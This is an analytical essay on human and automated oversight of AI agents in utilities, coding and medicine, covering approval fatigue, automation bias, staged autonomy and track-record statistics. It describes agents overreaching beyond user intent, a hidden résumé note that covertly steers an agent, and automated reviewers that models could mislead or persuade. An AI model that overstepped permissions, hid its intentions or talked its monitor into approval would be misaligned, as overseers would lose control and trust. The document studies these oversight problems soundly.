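There are good reasons to keep the rules flexible. A relay, a chlorine pump and a billing system need different kinds of oversight, and a legislature can't write a good rule for each. SB 833's approval rule, for example, would have applied to pump adjustments and major shutdowns alike, until its drafters added an exception so broad that it could have negated the rule. Models also improve quickly, so a limit based on what agents could do in 2024 might now forbid something safe or permit something dangerous that nobody had thought of.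 A utilities commission can revise a standard faster than a legislature can pass a bill.

Flexible standards work less well when the company interpreting them saves money by reading them loosely, like the grid company whose customers bore most of the damage. A word like "proportionate" gives such a company room to drop a worthwhile review. The regulator may find out only after an accident, and then has to argue about what "effective" meant. With a fixed limit, an inspector can check compliance beforehand, and smaller companies don't have to pay lawyers to work out what the standard requires.

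A fixed limit could also require the ability to disconnect the AI and return to human control, rather than human approval of every action. Montana's legislators removed this requirement, which was probably the best candidate for a fixed limit. It wouldn't slow normal operation, and it makes sense for both weak and strong models. Its weakness was the phrase "a reasonable amount of time", which a regulator could replace with a specific time limit for each kind of plant. At the water plant with the 30-minute tank, staff might have to show twice a year that they can notice a wrong dose, disconnect the agent and correct the dose within 20 minutes. For systems too fast for people to take over, the regulator could require CISA's other fallback, conventional automation.

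A second fixed limit could bar AI agents from changing the independent safety system or their own permissions. The six agencies already advise against letting agents modify their own privileges, and an inspector could test both parts of the rule by attempting each change from the agent's account. Neither limit requires a definition of "high impact". Regulators could reasonably leave most other choices to flexible standards, including which of an agent's ordinary actions need approval, as long as companies must publish the thresholds they choose.

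## Do people who approve an AI's actions catch its mistakes?

In three experiments from 2026, people who had to approve an AI agent's actions stopped between 14% and 76% of the bad ones. They did worst when bad requests were rare and came after many harmless ones, which is what a reviewer of a fairly good agent should expect. They did best when the approval prompt explained the action's consequences. The EU's AI Act doesn't specify what share of an AI system's mistakes human overseers must catch, although that share largely determines whether prior approval is worthwhile.

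### How closely people supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on two sets of data. One is a random sample of 998,481 *tool calls* (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) made by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. The other comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. They couldn't read the customers' records for privacy reasons, so they had Claude classify them and checked its classifications against internal data where possible.

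Claude judged that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the tool calls and that 0.8% of them were irreversible. Both figures are uncertain. In the researchers' checks, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, so they treat the 73% as an upper bound, though a customer may have a reviewer further down the line whom Anthropic can't see. The 0.8% may be too low, since Waghmare and Sufi at first overestimated how reversible agents' tools are. Even at 0.8%, the sample would include about 8,000 irreversible actions. Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where people can test and undo most changes, so a water company can learn very little from the averages.

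Human involvement also fell as tasks became more complex, from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving every step soon becomes impractical.

In the Claude Code data, experienced users let Claude act without approval more often than new users did, but they also interrupted it more often. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. New users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience used it in over 40%. The experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work Claude does between receiving a user's message and stopping.

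These two trends are compatible. Someone who approves every action seldom needs to interrupt, because they can refuse the next request. Once they turn the requests off, they can only stop the agent by interrupting it. Experienced users therefore move from approving actions in advance to supervising the agent as it works. Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign that these users are still paying attention. That may be right, but The Decoder, a technology news site, observed that experienced users "don't intervene much more often", and 91% of their turns still ran without interruption. Many interruptions also had little to do with danger, including the 17% in which Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting, or had harder projects, from the start.

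Later figures show that people set the goal and leave most of the decisions about how to reach it to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, and each message set off about ten actions. By the summer, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That is nearly twice the share Amazon reported for Kiro.

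### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%, almost the same as Kiro's. Users may be approving prompts without reading them, but the acceptance rates alone don't establish that.

The approval rate alone can't show whether reviewers catch mistakes. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 of them are bad. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves 97%. A reviewer who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but will catch only about one of the bad ones. Telling the two apart requires knowing which requests were bad. A high approval rate also doesn't necessarily come from fatigue or boredom. OpenAI has an automated reviewer, which can't get tired or bored, and it approves about 99% of the requests it sees, a higher share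 than people do.

There is evidence that people approve some actions carelessly. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its permission requests, so they are willing to refuse when they have something to think about. The comparison is imperfect, because a user may reject a safe plan in favour of a different approach. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than what the user wants. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity name approval fatigue as a core weakness of asking people to approve each action.

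Approval prompts are often too frequent or uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved everything in advance, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases the prompt didn't tell the user enough. A request to run setup.py, for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

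Software projects also keep records of human review over many months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects, 11,429 reviews in all. The researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. The share approved rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Between reviewers' first tenth of reviews and their last, the number of comments per review fell by 22%. (These approval rates are much lower than 97% partly because a reviewer can leave comments without approving or refusing anything.)

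The agents may have improved, in which case approving more and commenting less would be sensible. Yu and colleagues can't rule this out, since they had no measure of the code's quality. But they found that approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. The reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to be those whose comments fell most, which fits habituation but would also happen if they were finding fewer faults.

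### Letting another AI approve

If people approve nearly everything, software could do it instead. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model allows or blocks each action that could do real damage. In Anthropic's first published tests, the system blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so small a sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the second model correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean something up has not necessarily agreed to a permanent deletion.

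The approving model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. The engineers removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the approving model to make a bad decision. A human reviewer usually reads the explanations and may be persuaded by them.

OpenAI has a similar system for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions by agents inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sealed-off environment and needed no approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user, so people had to answer three prompts instead of 720. In tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of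 artificial cases of overreach.

Both companies attach warnings. Trębacz and colleagues write that testers misled the reviewer, and that the reviewer does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Anthropic says auto mode is not a substitute for careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still advised users to review such changes themselves. This advice is sensible for a power company, but it assumes that the human review will be careful.

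### Why people overlook a reliable machine's errors

Researchers studied this problem in cockpits and control rooms long before language models existed. Automation bias leads people to miss problems when the machine doesn't report them, or to follow the machine's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulator, some with an automated aid that usually alerted them to events but missed a few. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it missed, while students without it noticed 97% of the same events, although both groups had the same gauge readings.

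The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why better automation can make human oversight worse. Designers automate what they can and leave operators to watch for problems the machine can't handle. But operators who no longer do the work lose the skill and detailed knowledge they need to take over. They then have to take control when something unusual has happened, which is when the job is hardest. In 2009, the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the plane's speed sensors. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled a plane that was still flyable, and all 228 people on board died.

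People are more likely to miss something when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search cluttered images for a tool, much as airport staff search luggage for weapons. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one image in a hundred did, they missed 30%. Reducing an agent's errors from one in ten actions to one in a thousand is still worthwhile, but its reviewer will probably become less attentive and catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

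Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments on automation. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people coped worse when the automation failed. The harm was greatest when the machine selected actions as well as analysing information, as an AI agent does before it asks a person for approval.

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) analyzed 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. Working together tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI and worsen them when the AI was better. Few of these experiments involved agents that act by themselves, and today's models are much stronger, but the losses when the AI was better should worry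 anyone who plans to have novices review an AI with expert-level skill.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that Bainbridge's irony now applies to AI agents, because overseeing them wears away the skills that overseers need. They also warn that if tired users approve whatever plans are easy to skim, and a company treats each approval as a sign of good work, it may train its agents to write such plans. This mechanism is plausible, but the position paper reports no experiment that tests it.

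People may adapt to approving an AI agent's actions, as they adapted to search engines. One objection to this comparison is that a search engine gives its user a page to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to do something as part of a long plan. This objection is a good one for long plans but weaker for simple repeated tasks, where users may well learn which requests need closer checking.

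### Experiments with agents that misbehave

The largest recent experiment on approval comes from Anthropic. A research company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with an agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

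The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At a 5% refusal rate, the £200 review in the grid company example would barely pay for itself. Tiredness may not explain the whole drop, because the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

In this experiment, having a person review every command in addition to auto mode would have added almost nothing. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, while auto mode blocked 800 that the testers approved. If either could veto a command, together they would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

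There are two reasons to discount the result somewhat. Anthropic sells the product that performed better, and the testers were working on somebody else's project. A developer whose own database was in danger would probably check more carefully. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

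Academic researchers have also found low detection rates. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with an agent that an attacker had secretly compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a job applicant's résumé led the agent to recommend that applicant. Only 8.6% of participants noticed that the agent was misleading them. Most of the nine tasks weren't about approving a single action, so this figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's.

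### Does a better prompt help?

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless by themselves. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Several steps later, the agent copies the full invoice data into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so an ordinary approval prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

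One study divided 80 volunteers into four groups and gave each person 12 requests to approve an AI's action, half of them bad. The first group saw only a short description of the action and approved 55% of the bad requests. The second also saw the action's exact details and approved 43%. The third saw all of this plus the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps, and approved 33%. The fourth had the same facts as the third, with a sentence connecting them, such as a statement that the attachment came from the full invoice data, and approved 24%.

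Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last step, from 33% to 24%, could be due to chance. Better prompts also made people slower and more likely to refuse good requests. The typical decision took 16 seconds in the first group and 33 in the fourth, and refusals of good requests rose from 8% to 14%. Those drawbacks are worth accepting when the AI is making a payment or issuing a switching order, but not when it is adding a task to a to-do list.

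More explanation can also mislead people. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 people using an agent that browses the web. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. Most often the agent couldn't find the youth price and made an estimate, and only half of the participants in those cases noticed.

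In the second study, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the steps, and 65% when they saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though the tasks differed. The researchers built a new display based on these results and tested it in the third study. People found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A company that judged the display by speed and users' confidence would therefore have considered it a success. The study had only 12 participants, so it could have failed to detect a moderate gain in accuracy.

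### Do fewer prompts help?

If reviewers get tired, one remedy is to ask them less often. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who don't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten. A third group first set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

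People who answered all 18 prompts let 40% of the overreaching actions through, and those with the automated screen let 46% through. People who set their own rules saw only about 11 prompts each, but 60% of the overreaching actions went ahead. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, and when the agent asked, they usually said yes. All three groups felt about equally in control.

Eighteen prompts in about 11 minutes are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment can't show whether fewer prompts help at the end of a long day. It does show that cutting the number of prompts isn't enough by itself. The 40% figure overstates how careless people were. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the first group approved, perhaps because they wanted the call made. The first group let through 32% of the other six actions. Recruitment wasn't fully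 random, since Yan later added people to the third group alone.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Bad requests | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary prompts | 1,053 paid testers | One in each session | 14% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | Half of all requests | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, connected facts | 20 volunteers | Half of all requests | 76% |
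| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Yan, people's own rules | 35 people outside software | 7 of 18 | 40%, including automatic blocks |

The experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but reviewers caught the smallest share of bad requests in the only experiment where such requests were rare. Bad requests would usually be even rarer at a real company, so a company without its own measurements should assume that its reviewers catch a small minority of errors, not the 80% that an attentive reviewer might catch. None of the reviewers was a trained control-room operator. Such operators might do better, but training did not prevent the accidents at Three Mile Island and on flight 447.

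### Who takes the blame

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 such policies and presents evidence that people can't do the oversight expected of them. Green argues that the policies nevertheless reassure everyone that somebody is checking. Agencies can then adopt faulty algorithms they could not otherwise have justified, and both they and their suppliers can avoid responsibility for the results.

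Suppose a regulator would refuse to let an agent set chlorine levels if one setting in 100 is wrong, but allows it once the water company promises that an operator will approve every setting. If the operator catches 5% of the errors, 95 wrong settings in every 10,000 reach the pumps instead of 100. The regulator has then allowed a system that is hardly any safer than the one it would have refused.

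Weak oversight may be better than none, and Hossain and colleagues' results show how much better it can get. A human reviewer also does more than catch errors. A household that loses its electricity by mistake needs someone who can hear its complaint and reverse the decision. These points are fair, but they don't answer the argument that the regulator might have refused the agent altogether if nobody had offered a reviewer. Green doesn't want to abolish oversight. Under Green's proposal, agencies would have to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, then submit both claims to public review. In *Green* (Hindi, 2025), a University of Michigan news item, Green adds that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, which an agency could change.

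A reviewer may be blamed for an accident they had little control over. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the human operator of an automated system a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator may absorb the blame and protect the reputation of the technology and its makers.

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software detected her more than five seconds before impact but didn't identify her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

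This case also supports the main reply to Elish, that some operators could have prevented the accident. A driver who was watching the road might well have stopped in time, and drivers would have less reason to pay attention if nobody could blame them for failing to. Federal investigators named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation produces. For AI agents, it seems fair to hold reviewers responsible for errors that a competent person would have caught with the time and information they had. The company should answer for the rest, including any error that a reviewer misses because it sent them hundreds of prompts a day.

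### What a useful review needs

A company can often remove most approval prompts safely by restricting the agent's tools or letting an automated reviewer handle routine requests. But people who see only the requests that the reviewer flags will never see the ones it wrongly approves, so they should also check a random sample of approved actions. Structural changes should still go to a person. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that people engage more with a few large decisions than with many small ones. Nobody has yet shown that they catch a similar share of dangerous plans.

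The reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the agent, such as the protection engineer's own simulation in the relay example or, at a water plant, perhaps a second chlorine sensor. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the agent's recommendation, so it can't sway them. This takes longer than clicking a button. Even at the 33 seconds that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers needed for simple office tasks, 1,000 requests would take more than nine hours, so a company can't expect one person to properly review that many in a shift along with other duties.

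Reviewers, like plant operators, need regular practice without the AI. Companies can also test them by planting errors, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, the reviewer's true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%, which is precise enough to distinguish an attentive reviewer from one who catches 5%. The planted errors have to be as subtle as real ones, and must never reach the equipment, even if the reviewer approves them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the results for other purposes. The tests would be easier to accept if managers responded to a poor score by giving the reviewer a break or fewer requests, rather than a punishment.

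Finally, the reviewer has to be able to say no. Reviewers have a reason to approve if their bonus depends on how much work the agent completes, or if they must justify every refusal to a manager but not their approvals. The reviewer should gain nothing from the approval, and a refusal should stand unless someone with the same expertise overturns it in writing.

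## What evidence justifies giving an AI more autonomy?

Reviewing every action of an AI agent is expensive, and reviewers miss many of its mistakes, so companies will want to drop reviews once an agent has a good record. How good the record must be depends on the harm an error could do. A few hundred cases without a serious error may be enough to let an AI choose acne creams, but would be far too few to let one switch power lines.

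### ExxonMobil's procedure

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a procedure for deciding how much autonomy to give an AI system at ExxonMobil, the oil company where they all work. Reviewers first rate what the system can do, from C1 (it recognises patterns when someone calls it) to C5 (it can run an entire operation). This rating sets the highest level of autonomy they may permit. They then check whether the risk at that level is acceptable, moving down a level each time it isn't. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level, the designers have to change the system before anyone uses it.

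| Permitted level | What the agent may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | Carry out one task when someone calls it | Do the work, using the agent as a tool |
| A2, "instructions on" | Recommend, but not act | Decide and act |
| A3, "eyes on" | Carry out a series of steps, if people can approve or reverse them or there is another safeguard | Supervise |
| A4, "mind on" | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, even through irreversible actions | Set the goal and limits, and handle exceptions |
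| A5, "mind off" | Make and carry out decisions across the organisation | Set policies |

ExxonMobil has applied this to two systems. The first finds gaps in data from drilling sensors, works out what caused them and runs a job to fill them. It rates C4 because it can break down a goal like "find and fix data gaps" and coordinate several smaller agents that would each rate only C3. ExxonMobil allows it only A3 autonomy, one level below its ability. A person approves its riskier repairs because a bad one could corrupt other systems that use the data.

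The second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 reports a year from oil and gas fields. It can search databases, read engineering drawings and calculate equipment sizes, so it rates C3, but it is only allowed to make recommendations (A2).

Both systems operate one level below their ability, but only the first may act. One reason is that staff can check repaired data against the original source, whereas the adviser's conclusions often depend on engineering judgement and have no independent record to check against. The other is that staff can usually reverse a data repair, but nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. Staff can fully reverse a data repair only until another system uses the bad data, which is probably why a person still approves some repairs.

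Zheng and colleagues assess two of their own employer's systems and report no error rates for either. The two cases show only that ExxonMobil used the framework, although they write that the cases demonstrate its effectiveness. The framework relies on the company's own questionnaires to answer the central question of whether the risk is acceptable. They leave the question of how consistently reviewers assign levels for future work.

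The ceiling also works poorly for simple machines. A protective relay can't reason or plan, so it would presumably rate C1 and be limited to A1, where a person has to start each task. Yet for decades, relays have disconnected faulty power lines without human approval.

The procedure is more useful for preventing an agent's ability from settling how much autonomy it gets. It also lets a company raise or lower an agent's autonomy without reassessing its ability. Zheng and colleagues suggest raising autonomy as a company gains confidence and gets better at reversing mistakes, but they don't say how many successes would justify that confidence.

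### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails with probability *p* in each case, and the cases are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. That chance is about 5% when *np* is 3, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. So after *n* cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about

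3 ÷ *n*

If the true rate were higher than this, the agent would have failed at least once more than 95% of the time.

| Cases without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A run of 100 cases without a failure can't distinguish a nearly perfect agent from one that fails 3% of the time. A single failure in *n* cases raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, so showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would then take about 47,000 cases. The company should choose the number of cases before testing starts. Otherwise it can keep testing until the results look good, or explain away each failure as a bug it has since fixed.

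This is a demanding test. An agent that fails once in 10,000 cases on average has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 without a failure. Even an agent ten times better would fail the test about a quarter of the time. A company that requires agents to pass it will therefore waste effort reviewing some that no longer need it.

The invented grid company had to keep its £200 review until it could show that the agent got fewer than 1 in 20,000 switching orders wrong. That would take 60,000 orders without an error, or more than three years at 50 a day. If the company first installs the fence that limits the damage from any order to £50,000, the review is worth its cost only if the agent gets more than 1 order in 200 wrong. Ruling that out takes 600 orders without an error, which the agent could issue in 12 days. Reducing the harm from an error is often a much quicker way to justify autonomy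 than waiting for a longer record.

The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only a share *d* of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate becomes 3 ÷ (*n* × *d*). After 100 cases with no failures found, that bound is nearly 4% if the reviewer catches 80% of failures, and about 21% if the reviewer catches 14%, as the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment did. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having staff decide before they see the agent's answer, which would give better evidence and let the agent build a record before it is allowed to act.

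### Utah's AI prescribers

Utah is testing staged autonomy in medicine. Its Office of AI Policy runs a *regulatory sandbox*, in which a company can try a product under supervision while the state relaxes particular rules. One product, from Nolla Health, prescribes acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit.

*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes the pilot's three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards each day. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

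By the 3/*n* rule, the serious error rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 patients without a serious error, and as high as 0.6% after 500. If Nolla went on to treat 10,000 people, a rate of 0.6% would mean 60 serious errors. The patient numbers alone can't justify dropping the reviews, but they aren't all the state relies on.

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes stricter conditions than the article does. Two independent physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage. A pilot can apply to move to the next stage only if physicians agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI misses no "hard stops", the conditions under which it must refuse or refer a patient. The later reviews are less frequent than in the article, though. They take place weekly at first and then monthly, on a sample of at least 10%.

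But agreement is a weak measure of safety. If physicians disagree with 5 prescriptions out of 100, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be as high as 10%. Some disagreements are harmless differences of opinion, and a prescription that both physicians approve may still be wrong. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in earlier real cases, but no results from the Utah pilot seem to be public yet.

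The small numbers are tolerable because the AI is allowed to do so little. It can choose only from approved creams and gels, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid, and may not prescribe pills. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant, breastfeeding or suffering from severe acne. Most patients who get the wrong cream can stop using it. These limits reduce the harm from a wrong action, much as the fence does for the grid agent. They work less well when they depend on what patients report, since a patient may not know she is pregnant.

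The company also has to answer for mistakes. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), made with Nolla's parent company, forbids terms of use that limit liability for medical harm caused by the AI's outputs. Nolla must also carry malpractice insurance or insure itself.

### What an earlier pilot found

An older Utah pilot, in which an AI made by Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, has produced results. Under the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians would approve renewals for the first 250 patients in advance, review those for the next 1,000 afterwards, and then check 5–10% a month.

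In the first five months of Utah's prescription refill pilot, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two accepted the renewal 97% of the time. Doctronic would meet a 95% threshold only if the 97% figure were used. The sample was small, and the physicians worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review.

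The state has since fixed an important flaw in the original plan. Doctronic's list contained 191 drugs, so 250 prescriptions would have averaged fewer than two per drug. The AI could have qualified on blood-pressure tablets and then started renewing blood thinners by itself. Each group of medicines must now reach 250 prescriptions separately, and the state must still approve the switch to unsupervised renewals. If none of the 250 in a group goes wrong, the upper bound on that group's error rate is 1.2%. The state also removed two drugs, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

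In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that every refill needs a fresh clinical assessment, and that patients without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Same-day review can't measure this kind of failure, because a renewal can look correct today and still be the third in a row that should have prompted a blood test. The state would have to follow patients for a year or more to count such failures.

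Utah may also make it harder to leave the sandbox. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law that the state published on 24 November. Under the draft, "meaningful review" would not include checking a sample, checking after the patient has received the output, or letting the system go ahead unless a clinician objects. An AI without meaningful review could operate only under a temporary sandbox agreement. Nolla's later stages would lack such review, so even an excellent record wouldn't by itself give the company permanent permission.

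### Driverless cars, the best-measured case

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of American drivers. That rate was then about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the 3/*n* rule gives the distance, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover it.

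Robotaxi fleets have grown since that estimate, which seemed to rule out proving safety through driving alone. By September 2025 Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. It reported about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. An earlier study by Waymo's researchers, covering 56.7 million miles, found a reduction of about 85%. That figure rested on only two such crashes, so the true reduction could have been less than 50% or close to 100%.

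Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same cities, on similar kinds of road. This is much fairer than using the national average, which includes rural highways, but critics still have good objections. Waymo's own staff did the analysis, although outsiders can check much of the data because federal rules require the company to report crashes. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly answered the second objection by comparing insurance claims over 25 million miles, and found that Waymo had about 90% fewer injury claims than even drivers of the newest cars.

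The evidence about deaths was weaker. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University has long argued that Waymo hasn't driven far enough to establish its death rate. Even if no Waymo car had been in a fatal crash, 127 million miles would have been enough to show only that the rate was below about 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, twice the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

Serious injuries are easier to study because they are more common. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about one crash with a serious injury or death per 4 million miles, so about 13 million miles without such a crash would be enough to show that a driverless car is no worse. A water company could similarly count near misses, such as the times its independent safety system stops the dosing pump. But near misses predict disasters only if both have the same causes, and an AI may have rare failures that resemble none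 of its common ones.

A low average crash rate can also hide a specific fault. In 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing. Waymo recalled its software that December. The fault barely affected the crash statistics, but every car running the software could have had it. Anyone deciding how much autonomy to give such a system should look at individual dangerous incidents as well as the overall crash rate.

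Waymo's evidence is still far better than what exists for AI agents in power or water plants. It comes from real operation, includes a comparison with human drivers, and measures outcomes that matter to the public. A grid company could collect similar evidence by recording how often its staff issue wrong switching orders. It would need that error rate before claiming that an agent does better.

### Why evidence expires

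An AI system's track record describes the version that produced it. Suppose an agent handles 100 cases a day and its supplier replaces the model every three months. Each version will handle about 9,000 cases, so even a perfect record can't show a failure rate below 1 in 3,000 before the next version arrives. Results from the old version count as evidence about the new one only if the new one behaves similarly on recorded cases. Waymo's figures have the same weakness, because they combine miles driven by many versions of its software.

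Even a small adjustment can give an AI cases that its earlier results don't cover. Doctronic's physicians thought the AI was "overly cautious" in 31% of the cases it declined to renew, and co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The AI would then approve cases that it used to pass to a person. These are probably harder than average, and the 91% agreement rate doesn't cover them.

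New tools can also make an agent's track record unreliable as evidence. An agent that has drafted 10,000 emails without a serious mistake hasn't shown that it can safely send them. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, advise users to reassess an agent whenever its abilities, tools or setting change. Their framework scores each agent on 12 dimensions, including reversibility, and a single score in the worst category puts the agent in the high-risk tier. If a new tool lets an agent take an irreversible action and its reversibility score falls to the worst category, the agent is therefore high-risk even if its other 11 scores are good.

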